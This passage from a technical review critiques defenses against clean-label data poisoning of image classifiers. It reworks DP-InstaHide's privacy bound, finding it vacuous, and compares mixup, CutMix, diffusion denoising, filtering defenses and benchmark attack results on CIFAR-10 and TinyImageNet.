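2. With probability $k/n$, the victim does draw $x_0$. Swapping $x_0$ for a random image outside the group would turn this into an ordinary mixture from $D'$. The swap moves the average by at most $1/k$, so it changes the density by a factor of at most $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$ in either direction.
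3. Adding the two cases gives

$$\Big(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}e^{-1/(k\sigma)}\Big)\, q(z) \;\le\; p(z) \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big)\, q(z)$$

4. The logarithm of the right-hand factor is $A$, and the left-hand factor gives $B$. Each new mixture can multiply the odds again, so the loss for $T$ mixtures is $T$ times as large.
5. The right-hand factor is a weighted average of 1 and $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$, so it can't exceed $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$. This gives the simpler bound, $T/(k\sigma)$.

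$A$ is never smaller than $B$, so $A$ alone determines the privacy loss.

The experiments add noise to the pixels but not to the labels. *DP-CDA* (Saha, Tonoy and Imtiaz, 2024), a later method that mixes images of the same class and adds Gaussian noise, also adds noise to the labels, and in its formula the privacy loss becomes infinite without label noise. The omission matters less for the argument about poisoning, because clean-label poisons leave the labels unchanged.

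### How much does mixing add to the guarantee?

Borgnia and colleagues conclude that mixing $k$ images makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger than noise alone. The simpler bound does fall by a factor of $k$, but how the exact expression changes with $k$ depends on the amount of noise.

When the noise is small, $1/(k\sigma)$ is large and the exponential dominates:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{dp}} \approx T\Big(\frac{1}{k\sigma} - \log\frac{n}{k}\Big)$$

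The first term is much larger than the second at very low noise, so the loss falls about $k$-fold. When the noise is large, $1/(k\sigma)$ is small and

$$\varepsilon_{\text{dp}} \approx \frac{T}{n\sigma}$$

The mixture width has dropped out, so mixing more images hardly improves the guarantee at all.

The table shows the loss for $n = T = 50{,}000$, one epoch's worth of CIFAR-10 mixtures. The figures are calculated from the theorem; Borgnia and colleagues do not report them. The second column converts $\sigma$ to noise per pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

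| $\sigma$ after rescaling | Noise scale per pixel value | Privacy loss, $k = 1$ | Privacy loss, $k = 4$ | Reduction from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000204 | 16 | 2.45 billion | 612 million | 4-fold |
| 0.0627 | 49,152 | 256,000 | 211 | 1,200-fold |
| 1 | 783,360 | 1.72 | 1.14 | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 7,833,600 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 1.04-fold |

In the second row, mixing helps by far more than a factor of $k$. But the noise there is about 190 times the brightness range, and the privacy loss of 211 is still much too large to protect anyone.

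For a whole training set, the theorem gives no better guarantee than adding the same noise without mixing. The classical method adds noise to each image once and publishes the result, for a total privacy loss of $1/\sigma$. Borgnia and colleagues compare this with $1/(k\sigma)$, but that is the loss for a single mixture. If the victim makes as many mixtures as there are images, then $T = n$ and the theorem's loss is at least $1/\sigma$, whatever the mixture width $k$.

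For example, suppose the victim shuffles the dataset so that every image enters exactly $k$ mixtures in each epoch. Replacing one image changes $k$ mixtures by at most $1/k$ each, so the total change is at most 1 and the privacy loss is $1/\sigma$ for every $k$. The same cancellation undermines the dilution argument.

Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues (2023) found a related problem when they combined mixup with DP-SGD in *DP-Mix*. Ordinary mixup lets each image influence two of the gradients the victim sums, so the victim has to double the noise to keep the same guarantee. On CIFAR-10, with a privacy loss of 8, standard DP-SGD without mixup reached 72.5 percent accuracy. In the setup that allowed mixup, accuracy was 49.7 percent without it and 50.1 percent with it. Bao and colleagues got better results by mixing only altered copies of the same image, which keeps each image's influence within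 its original limit.

### The guarantee against 500 poisons

The first row of the table uses a noise level that Borgnia and colleagues tested, 16/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so two images can differ by a total of 3,072. Rescaling this distance to 1 shrinks the noise by the same factor:

$$\sigma = \frac{16/255}{3072} \approx 0.0000204, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma} = 48{,}960$$

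With four images per mixture and 50,000 mixtures, the simpler bound is

$$\frac{T}{k\sigma} = 50{,}000 \times \frac{48{,}960}{4} = 612 \text{ million}$$

The exact expression lowers this by less than a tenth of a percent. For 500 poisons, the exponent in Ma and colleagues' bound is 500 times as large, about 306 billion, so the guarantee does not rule out an attack that succeeds practically every time. The guarantee also covers only one epoch, and a victim who draws new mixtures for 40 epochs makes 2 million of them, which raises the privacy loss to about 24 billion.

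Borgnia and colleagues plot the theoretical loss against the mixture width, also with $n = T = 50{,}000$. They don't explain how they convert noise per pixel into $\sigma$, although the conversion greatly affects the result. Using 16/255 directly as $\sigma$ gives the loss of 211 in the second row of the table, but this would be correct only if whole images, not single pixel values, differed by at most 1. Even a loss of 211 would still give an exponent of about 105,000 for 500 poisons.

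Much of the 612 million comes from the extremely unlikely event that the victim draws the same image for all 50,000 mixtures, which the guarantee has to cover because $\delta$ is zero. The guarantee also covers an attacker who replaces an image completely, although a real poison changes each pixel by at most 16/255. If we apply that limit and let each poison enter exactly four mixtures per epoch, the largest change to a pixel equals the noise scale, so each poison adds 1 to the exponent for each of its 3,072 pixel values. The total for 500 poisons is about 1.5 million, which is still too large for the guarantee to be useful.

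Besides the proof being loose, noise of this size doesn't hide a poison. In a four-image mixture, a poison that uses its whole perturbation bound shifts every pixel value by 4/255, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 23/255. Someone who knew the images and the attacker's pattern could combine the evidence from all 3,072 values, and the pattern would stand out by almost ten standard deviations. If the noisy mixture still protects the victim, training must be exploiting the pattern less effectively than such an observer could.

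### What the noise did in experiments

Borgnia and colleagues tested the method against an adaptive gradient-matching attack, using the same CIFAR-10 settings as their tests without noise. They varied the mixture width and the noise, and reported that the theory predicts the defense's success "surprisingly well".

They also added noise to CutMix and MaxUp, at scales from 2/255 to 32/255, and found that it helped there too. MaxUp with noise of 16/255 worked best, with no adaptive attacks succeeding, compared with 20 percent for MaxUp without noise. If both rates come from 20 trials, the difference is four successes against none, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 5 percent of the time even if the noise did nothing. Zero successes in 20 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent.

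The loss of accuracy is harder to state, because the paper only plots it on a chart. MaxUp alone reduced accuracy by 6 points in the 2020 tests, and Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge that noise, unlike mixup, doesn't improve a model's performance. The combination that stopped the attack is therefore unlikely to be among those that reduce accuracy only slightly.

### Does the theorem explain the defense?

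The theorem predicts that adding more noise or mixing more images should strengthen the defense, and the experiments show the same pattern. But nearly every other explanation of the defense predicts this too. A sharper test is possible because, at low noise, the theoretical privacy loss depends almost entirely on the product $k\sigma$. Mixing two images with noise of 16/255 should therefore protect the victim about as well as mixing four images with noise of 8/255. If one of these defenses worked much better, something other than the privacy loss would have to explain the difference.

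Results without noise count against the theorem as an explanation. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the privacy loss becomes infinite, so the theorem guarantees no protection. Yet four-image mixup stopped nearly all the basic attacks without noise. The theorem's guarantee is also the same for basic and adaptive attacks, although adapting the attacks undid much of mixup's protection. MaxUp with cutout gave the strongest result with noise, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it doesn't average images.

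Ma and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiments, where private training resisted attacks better than their bound predicted, but they did not identify the cause. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that differential privacy guards against a worst case that rarely occurs in practice. This may well be true, but a bound can't explain why most attacks fail if it allows all of them to succeed.

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, also object that the bound compares a poisoned private model with a clean private model, which may already classify the target badly. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 5s by adding five mislabeled copies of each target to the training data. Their measure of vulnerability is 0 if the defense fully restores the undefended model's clean result and 1 if it does no better than no defense. The median was 9.2 at a privacy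 loss of 2 and 27.3 at the stronger privacy setting of 0.5, so the privacy noise harmed the target's classification more than the poisoning had, and stronger privacy increased the harm.

They then trained without noise and only clipped the gradients, the other component of DP-SGD. For all but the tightest clipping limit, this beat ordinary training in 45 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the limit. They conclude that when private training resists poisoning, the resistance probably comes from robust steps such as clipping, not from privacy itself. Similarly, DP-InstaHide's resistance could come mostly from the augmentation.

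The 2021 title contains the phrase "Provably Defusing Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks". The later workshop version by Borgnia and colleagues has a weaker claim in its title, that augmentations "Provably Enhance Guarantees Against Dataset Manipulations". This is closer to what the theorem supports, but the enhanced guarantee is still vacuous at the tested noise levels.

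## Later tests of augmentation beside other defenses

The privacy guarantee is too weak to matter in practice, so the case for mixing images depends on experiments. Borgnia and a small group of co-authors ran most of those described so far, and a few independent tests followed. Other researchers developed rival defenses, and their results help show how much one can conclude from a drop in poison success.

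### Mixup and CutMix on a vision transformer

Peery's *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Oregon, contains the most direct of these tests. The victim's network is DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. Unlike the ResNets in the earlier tests, it splits an image into square patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others. DeiT's standard training recipe includes mixup and CutMix, so a victim who follows it applies the defense by default.

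Peery first used that recipe to fine-tune a pretrained DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-100. The Witches' Brew attack failed with 50 poisons (0.1 percent of the training set) and a loose perturbation bound of 32/255. On CIFAR-10, with only crops and flips, the attack succeeded in all eight runs. But Peery had also raised the poison budget to 1 percent and changed the dataset, the image size and the target, so mixing may not explain the different results.

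In another experiment, the attack succeeded despite the heavy augmentation. Peery trained the network for five epochs, made the poisons using its exact current weights, and resumed training with the poisons in the data. Mixup and CutMix stayed on, the poison budget was again 0.1 percent, and the perturbation bound was again 32/255. After five more epochs, the network gave the target the adversarial label. This was a single run, and few real attackers could intervene partway through training. Still, if mixing stopped poisons simply by fading them, this attack should have failed too. The result fits better with the mismatch explanation.

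Peery's last experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of mixing. Every network was trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker always tried to get the same dog photo classified as a frog, using 50 poisons and a bound of 32/255. In the mixing runs, Peery applied either mixup or CutMix to every batch and also smoothed the labels, which moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes. The attacker prepared the poisons on a network trained the same way as the victim's, so this was an adaptive attack of the kind Borgnia and colleagues tested.

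Peery also varied how the attacker chose which frogs to perturb. Witches' Brew chooses them at random. The second method chooses images whose pixels have the most immediate influence on the gradient match, and the third chooses those whose gradients are already closest to the mislabeled target's. The table shows the number of successful attacks and the typical probability the trained network gave to "frog" for the dog photo, calculated from Peery's average losses.

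| How the attacker chose images | Crops and flips only | With mixup, CutMix and label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| At random (Witches' Brew) | 0 of 3 (0.02%) | 0 of 3 (1.2%) |
| Most influential pixels | 0 of 3 (4.7%) | 0 of 3 (2.3%) |
| Closest gradients | 3 of 3 (82%) | 0 of 2 (4.4%) |

Mixing could reduce the number of successes only in the bottom row, because the other attacks failed even without it. If mixing had no effect, a split of three successes in three runs and none in two would still occur by chance one time in ten. All five runs also involve the same dog. The top row suggests another reason for the first failure on CIFAR-100, since 50 randomly chosen poisons may have been too few.

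Mixing probably didn't help the attacker, even though the probability of "frog" in the top row rose from 0.02 to 1.2 percent. Smoothed and mixed labels train a network not to put all its probability on one class, so every wrong class gets a little more, whether or not anyone has poisoned the data.

Peery recommends mixup and CutMix for security-critical uses and presents the finding as new, although Borgnia and colleagues had published theirs in 2020. The advice is sensible for transformers, which are usually trained with both methods anyway. But the thesis adds only a little evidence that they work, and it doesn't give the clean accuracy of the networks in this last experiment.

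### When the attacker expects the wrong augmentation

*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested mismatch more thoroughly, though only with ordinary augmentation. The attacker wants the victim to misclassify a physical car from any angle and has ten photos of it. Poison success is the share of other photos of the car that receive the adversarial label. The poisons make up 1 percent of CIFAR-10, with perturbations bounded by 16/255. For each setting, Chen and colleagues made 10 sets of poisons, each from a different random seed, and trained 8 networks on each set. With the original gradient-matching objective, poison success was as follows:

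| | Victim uses crops and flips | Victim uses no augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker prepares for crops and flips | 82.4% | 12.1% |
| Attacker doesn't prepare for them | 38.8% | 39.3% |

The attack did worst when the attacker prepared for the wrong training recipe, expecting augmentation when the victim used none. Using crops and flips made practically no difference against an attacker who hadn't prepared for them, so augmentation by itself gave this victim no protection.

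Chen and colleagues designed an attack that matches both the length and direction of the target's gradient, and it was less sensitive to augmentation. It succeeded 90.1 percent of the time when the attacker and the victim both used augmentation, 79.4 percent when neither did, 62.9 percent when only the victim did, and 33.6 percent when only the attacker did.

If heavy augmentation behaves the same way, poisons prepared for mixup may do badly against a victim who doesn't use it. Borgnia and colleagues tested prepared attackers only against victims who used the expected method. A victim who kept the method secret, or chose it at random, might therefore get more protection than those results suggest.

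Chen and colleagues also tried altering every training image once, before training. Slight blurring did nothing to stop the stronger of their attacks, which still succeeded 90 percent of the time. JPEG compression cut that attack's success rate to 0.07 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 92.0 to 83.6 percent. Reducing the number of brightness levels cut the success rate to 2.5 percent and clean accuracy to 89.3 percent. The attacker hadn't prepared for any of these changes, so these tests are like those of mixup against the basic attacks, not the adaptive ones.

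### Training on self-made poisons

A defender can also train the network directly against poisons. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, the defender randomly splits each training batch, putting about three quarters of the images in one group and treating the rest as stand-in targets. The defender then runs a short poisoning attack on the first group, with 5 rounds of optimization instead of the usual 250, and trains on the whole batch with its original, correct labels. This trains the network to classify targets correctly when poisons are present.

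Over 20 trials of from-scratch training, the defense reduced gradient matching's success rate from 90 percent to zero and MetaPoison's from 69.5 to 10 percent. The attacker knew about the defense and made the poisons on a network trained with it.

The paper presents mixup and cutout as special cases of the same idea. If the attacker lays a faint copy of the target over each poison, a defender who imitates the attack blends pairs of training images, as in mixup. If the attacker adds a patch and the defender makes it gray, the result is cutout. Mixup also blends the labels, but this matters less than it seems, since Zhang and colleagues showed that mixup is equivalent to moving an image toward another one while keeping its label. On this view, mixup trains the model against a crude attack that doesn't optimize anything, so we might expect it to protect less well than training against gradient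 matching.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* includes a chart comparing augmentations, filters, DP-SGD and other defenses against gradient matching under equal conditions, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 1 percent budget and a 16/255 bound. In the accompanying text, the paper claims that its own defense protects much better than the filters and loses less accuracy than DP-SGD, but it doesn't discuss how the augmentations did.

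The paper gives exact figures for copying random patches between training images, a method it equates with CutMix, but only against patch-trigger backdoors. The attacker put a small trigger patch on 5 percent of the training images. The defense cut the attack's success rate from 69.9 to 25.8 percent for a checkerboard trigger and from 79.7 to 25.6 percent for a logo. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point or less, and training took no longer. Another defense, which searched for the most harmful patch in each batch, took more than six hours instead of 17 minutes and left the success rates at 62.7 and 79.9 percent, respectively.

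A separate comparison used Bullseye Polytope as the attack and trained only the last layer. Training on self-made poisons reduced the attack's success from 100 to 10 percent, but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and made training take five times as long. Two filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, stopped every attack and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The same filters had let many attacks through in the DP-InstaHide test. Their task was easier here because 500 poisons clustered around one target and the filters were given the exact number of poisons in advance. Any difference between these results and mixup's 2021 scores would reflect the two setups more than the defenses.

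Mixing the poisons with other images while optimizing them could strengthen or weaken the attack. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, running the whole defense inside the optimization weakened the attack because the poisons became too hard to optimize. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, however, applying random crops and flips during optimization made the attack stronger.

### Noise and a diffusion model

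In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) try to remove the attacker's perturbations before training starts. The victim adds random noise to every training image, then runs the result through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The noise obscures the perturbations, and the diffusion model restores a plausible picture without them. The victim can then train on the restored images with any method, including mixup.

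The method comes with a guarantee, but only if the victim trains many networks on differently restored copies of the data and lets them vote. If a share $p$ of the networks agree on a label, the guarantee covers changes to the training set up to a total size of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99.9 percent agreement, $r$ is about 0.77. A single poison that uses a full 16/255 bound has a size of 3.48 on the same scale, and the attacker has 500 of them. So the guarantee doesn't cover the attacks in the experiments, much like the one for DP-InstaHide. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the gap and point out that attacks fail even at perturbation sizes where they can't certify anything.

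In practice they trained one network per attack and didn't use a vote. With a bound of 16/255, they ran each attack 100 times, which makes these results much more precise than those for mixup. When the victim started from a pretrained network, light denoising ($\sigma = 0.1$) reduced Bullseye Polytope's success from 100 percent to zero and barely changed accuracy. Training from scratch was harder to protect. The same setting cut gradient matching's success from 65 to 9 percent but also lowered accuracy from 92.3 to 86.5 percent.

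The next table shows how other defenses did in the same tests. Deep k-NN removes each image whose label differs from that of most of its nearest neighbors. Adversarial training alters each training image to make it harder to classify. Run-off election combines the votes of 250 networks. Friendly noise, from Liu and colleagues, adds weak random noise to each image, along with noise chosen to disturb the network's output as little as possible.

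| Defense | Gradient matching success (%) | Accuracy in those runs (%) | Bullseye Polytope success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 92.3 | 100 |
| Deep k-NN | 3 | 86.3 | 25 |
| DP-SGD | 4 | 76.0 | 7 |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 66.5 | 96 |
| Friendly noise | 8 | 87.6 | 10 |
| Run-off election | 10 | 70.2 | not tested |
| Diffusion denoising | 9 | 86.5 | 0 |

Hong and colleagues call their denoising method by far the most effective of the existing defenses. The Bullseye Polytope results support this, but against gradient matching, four of the other five defenses had slightly lower poison success than denoising. Friendly noise did as well as denoising on both measures. It is the closest defense in the table to heavy augmentation, because it changes the images during training and doesn't try to find the poisons. The table doesn't include mixup or CutMix, although the paper lists DP-InstaHide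 among earlier defenses.

Denoising also did much worse when Hong and colleagues limited the overall size of each perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. At the light setting, gradient matching still succeeded 54 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent without a defense. More noise cut the attack's success rate to 10 percent, but accuracy fell to 72.3 percent. Researchers have generally tested mixup with per-pixel limits, so it may have a similar weakness.

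### Removing suspicious images

EPIC, the defense in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, uses gradients to look for poisons. At intervals during training, the victim picks central examples in each class and assigns every other image to the central example with the most similar gradient. The victim then drops any central example that has no other images assigned to it. The idea is that the few effective poisons have gradients unlike those of their own class and unlike one another.

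The paper groups strong augmentation with defenses that often reduce a model's performance significantly. This grouping is fair for four-image mixup and MaxUp, but not for two-image mixup or CutMix.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) gives the victim's filter 22 verified images to learn from, two clean ones from each CIFAR-10 class and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a different dataset measures how similar every other training image is to each of these 22. Each verified image then counts as a vote for clean or poison, weighted by its similarity to the image being checked, and the victim removes that image if at least half of the weighted vote is for poison.

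Against gradient-matching poisons with a bound of 16/255, SAGE removed about 900 images, including about 480 of the 500 poisons. Over 20 trials, poison success fell from 95 to 5 percent. To use SAGE, the victim must already have identified two poisons, whereas mixing doesn't require any known poisons.

Han and colleagues compare SAGE with seven other defenses, including EPIC and Deep k-NN. All seven search for poisons to remove, and none is an augmentation method. The paper therefore doesn't report up-to-date results for mixup or CutMix, or show whether a victim would do better by mixing images or by filtering them.

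### An accuracy loss that missing images can't explain

EPIC matched SAGE's 5 percent attack success rate in that test, but it discarded about 20,200 of the 50,000 training images. Only about 60 of those were poisons, while discarding the same number at random would have removed about 200. The share of poisons in the training data had therefore risen by the time EPIC finished, yet the attack nearly always failed.

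Perhaps the 60 included the poisons that mattered, since only about 40 of 500 did in the original EPIC experiments. But Deep k-NN's results in the same test are harder to explain this way. It removed only about 225 images, 39 of them poisons, yet poison success dropped from 95 to 10 percent and clean accuracy from 94.9 to 90.1 percent. Removing less than half a percent of the training images can't plausibly lower accuracy by almost five points.

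The same pattern appears in Hong and colleagues' study. Against gradient matching, Deep k-NN removed 495 images but missed 469 of the 500 poisons. Poison success still fell from 65 to 3 percent, and accuracy fell by six percentage points.

Something else about training must have differed between the defended and undefended networks. The defended networks may have trained without crops and flips. Leaving these out usually lowers a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by several points, and in the tests by Chen and colleagues, it cut poison success from 82 to 12 percent when the attacker had prepared for crops and flips. Accuracy and poison success could therefore both drop even if the defense did nothing. Neither paper mentions such a change, and a different learning rate or training length might also be responsible.

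Separate results in *SAGE* support the suspicion. Han and colleagues trained all the networks in their backdoor tests with one fixed recipe that included crops and flips. In those tests, filtering with SAGE lowered accuracy by at most half a point for three of the four attacks and by 2.4 points for the other. Against gradient matching, filtering lowered accuracy by about five points, although it removed less than 2 percent of the images.

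However, when Hong and colleagues limited the overall size of the perturbations, light denoising lowered accuracy by the same six points, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Whatever lowered the accuracy was therefore not enough to defeat every version of the attack.

The missing control is an undefended network trained on all the poisons with exactly the same recipe as the defended ones. Hong and colleagues ran something similar while trying to recover lost accuracy. They started some networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large photo collection. Even without denoising, this change in starting weights cut Bullseye Polytope's success from 100 to 4 percent and gradient matching's from 65 to 14 percent. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 8 and 6 points, respectively.

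## How ordinary training settings change attack success

Different starting weights are one of several ordinary training choices that can make an attack fail without any defense. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the effect of several others by re-creating published attacks in their original settings, then changing one part of the setup at a time. Their results matter for interpreting tests of mixup, because stopping an attack is weak evidence that a defense works if a different network or optimizer would also have stopped it.

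### Feature collision and Convex Polytope, one change at a time

The original tests of these two attacks used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pretrained networks and mostly with fixed pairs of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per setting and varied the pretrained network, images and classes. A success rate from 100 trials has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between two rates near 50% can easily be due to chance.

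In the feature-collision baseline, the victim starts with an AlexNet variant, a small, older network, trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker perturbs 50 training images, with a soft penalty on the changes instead of a hard bound. The victim then trains every layer for 20 more epochs on the same dataset with the poisons included. In the Convex Polytope baseline, the victim starts with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and retrains only the last layer, on 500 of the same images. Five of these are poisons, with perturbations bounded by 25.5/255. The attacker knows the victim's network in both cases.

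In both baselines, the network has already learned the ten classes from clean copies of the same images, so neither is transfer learning in the usual sense. The table shows poison success in each baseline and after each change.

| Change to the baseline | Feature collision (%) | Convex Polytope (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 |
| Normalization, crops and flips in pretraining, with the Adam optimizer | 42 | 37 |
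| The same, with the SGD optimizer | 51 | 12 |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 (no change) |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 7 | 80 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 |
| Victim's architecture differs from the attacker's | 4 | 16 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 |

Each change greatly reduced feature collision's success. Convex Polytope's success barely changed under the tighter bound, and it increased when the victim moved to new classes.

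The original papers' choice of classes did not inflate either attack's success rate. On those class pairs, feature collision succeeded 80 percent of the time and Convex Polytope 83 percent, somewhat less than on random pairs.

### Crops and flips before the poisons arrive

Normalization rescales each color channel's pixel values to a standard mean and spread. Adam and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) are two common methods for updating a model's weights. Adam adapts the step size for each weight, while SGD uses one learning rate for all of them.

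Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison. Convex Polytope's success rate supports this, falling from 37 percent with Adam to 12 percent with SGD. But feature collision's success rate was 9 percentage points higher with SGD than with Adam, a difference that could be chance. The paper's list of pretrained networks also includes no ResNet-18 trained with Adam, so it is unclear which stage of training the optimizer change affected for Convex Polytope.

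The 12 percent figure comes from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 19.09 percent. That rate is impossible with 100 trials but matches 21 successes in 110, so it may come from a different run. Most of the attacks failed by either figure.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of crops and flips on poisons. For feature collision, Schwarzschild and colleagues added normalization at the same time, although the Convex Polytope baseline already had it. More importantly, they describe the change as part of pretraining, which happens before any poison enters the data. Crops and flips at that stage change the network the attacker works against but don't disturb the attacker's pattern.

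With the additions, test accuracy also rose, from 74 to 82 percent with Adam and 86 percent with SGD for the AlexNet variant, and from 87 to 95 percent for ResNet-18. A more accurate network may place the target more firmly among the images of its own class, where a few poisons can't pull it across the boundary.

Augmented pretraining appears to give no protection by itself. Every CIFAR-100 network that Schwarzschild and colleagues list used normalization, crops, flips and SGD, yet Convex Polytope succeeded in all 100 trials. It succeeded in only 12 when the same settings were added to pretraining on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 network has already trained on thousands of clean images from the target's class, while the CIFAR-100 network must learn that class from the 50 examples in the fine-tuning set.

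The fall in feature collision's success rate from 92 to 16 percent in the CIFAR-100 test is misleading, because the test also replaced the AlexNet variant with ResNet-18. Feature collision had succeeded only 4 percent of the time on a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, so moving to new classes made the attack more successful.

This may explain why two versions of the paper draw opposite conclusions about separate pretraining data. The earlier version reports that every attack designed for transfer learning did better with it, while the later version reports that every attack except Convex Polytope did worse. The earlier claim is correct when the results are compared with ResNet-18 victims, and the later claim is correct when they are compared with the original baselines.

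### Why feature collision fails so easily

The 4 percent success rate against ResNet-18 probably isn't due to the attacker not knowing the victim's architecture. The test kept the other baseline conditions, so the attacker presumably made the poisons on a ResNet-18 too. The success rate was also 4 percent when the attacker made the poisons on the AlexNet variant and the victim used ResNet-18.

The tighter bound of 8/255 weakens the baseline attack because it removes most of the 30 percent blend of the target into each base image. The blend changes a pixel value by more than 8 wherever the two images differ by more than about 27. In *MetaPoison*, feature collision without the blend also failed in nearly the same fine-tuning setup.

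Convex Polytope doesn't use this trick, and its drop in success from 88 to 80 percent under the tighter bound could be due to chance. This result therefore doesn't support Schwarzschild and colleagues' claim that the bound significantly weakened every attack.

### The standardized benchmark

To compare attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that gives every attack the same randomly chosen targets and base images and the same 8/255 perturbation bound. The victim applies normalization, crops and flips to all training images, including the poisons.

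In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, 25 of the 2,500 training images are poisons. The attacker has access to the white-box victim's ResNet-18, while the black-box victims use VGG11 and MobileNetV2. The from-scratch score is the average over the three architectures.

A parallel set of tests uses TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. The from-scratch version has only 25 trials. The table gives poison success in percent.

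| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box transfer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | 32 |

No attack is best in every setting. Bullseye Polytope's large lead in white-box transfer learning nearly disappears when the victim uses a network unfamiliar to the attacker. On TinyImageNet, it succeeded in 11 of 25 from-scratch trials, compared with 8 for Witches' Brew, so feature-space attacks can work against networks with random starting weights despite the near-zero results on CIFAR-10.

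In the earlier single-change test of Convex Polytope, five poisons among 500 images succeeded every time against a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100. In the benchmark setting, with the same numbers of poisons and images and the same kind of network, the success rate was 19 percent. The benchmark has a tighter bound, but tightening the bound reduced success by only 8 points in the original setup. The benchmark also uses SGD, fine-tunes for longer, and applies crops and flips to the poisons. At least one of these three differences probably matters a great deal, but no test isolates their effects.

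Some benchmark scores are uncertain. For white-box transfer, an appendix table in the benchmark paper by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues lists success rates of 16 percent for feature collision and 24 percent for Convex Polytope, instead of 22 and 33 percent. The benchmark's web page also gives the higher figures. Hong and colleagues re-ran the test with the same settings and measured 13 percent for feature collision, 24 percent for Convex Polytope and 100 percent for Bullseye Polytope.

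Chance can't explain the gap between 85 and 100 percent for Bullseye Polytope, so the two runs must have differed in some way. The victims' clean accuracy also differed. Schwarzschild and colleagues report about 80 percent for ResNet-18 trained on this small dataset, while Hong and colleagues got about 70 percent and objected that a network this weak might mislabel the target through ordinary error. If such errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would produce the adversarial label only 2 or 3 percent of the time, which matters only for the single-digit scores.

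The average success rate of Witches' Brew depends on which MobileNetV2 result is used. Schwarzschild and colleagues list 25 percent, which gives an average of 26 percent. Chen and colleagues list 36 percent for the same attack on the same benchmark, which raises the average to 29.67 percent.

### What a 1 percent budget leaves out

Feature collision's low score owes a lot to the benchmark's small budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the 2,500 fine-tuning images and allowed more poisons:

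| Poisons among 2,500 images | Feature collision (%) | Convex Polytope (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 33 |
| 50 | 23 | 24 |
| 100 | 59 | 38 |
| 250 | 93 | 49 |

They describe the gains from a larger budget as almost always small, which doesn't fit feature collision's rise from 22 to 93 percent. The two attacks also switch order, plausibly because each feature-collision poison can work alone.

However, the 93 percent figure is for an extreme budget of 250 poisons. The fine-tuning set has 250 images per class, and the attacker draws all the base images from one class and so alters every training image in it.

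To estimate a real attacker's budget, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). Someone who controlled one popular website might therefore be able to poison 10 percent of a class, the benchmark's budget of 25 images, but not the whole class.

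A larger budget did little to help feature collision when the attacker didn't know the victim's network. With 250 poisons made on one network, the attack succeeded 17 percent of the time in the black-box test. Making the poisons on several architectures at once raised that to 69 percent, and raised Convex Polytope's black-box success from 5 to 37 percent. The low black-box scores in the main benchmark are therefore partly due to making the poisons on a single network.

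Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poisoning budget at 1 percent in the original setups and increased the dataset from 500 images to 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46 to 78 percent, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100 to 26 percent. Each figure comes from about 50 trials, but the changes are too large to attribute to chance.

In the benchmark setup, where both attacks target a frozen network, feature collision's success rate showed no clear trend. It was 2 percent with 5 poisons among 500 images, 23 percent with 100 among 10,000, and 18 percent with 500 among 50,000. Convex Polytope's success rate peaked at 33 percent with 25 poisons and fell to 4 percent with 500.

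Hong and colleagues found a similar order on the full dataset. With 500 poisons and a 16/255 bound, feature collision succeeded 68.8 percent of the time in white-box transfer and Convex Polytope 12.2 percent. The benchmark's 2,500-image results had the two attacks in the opposite order.

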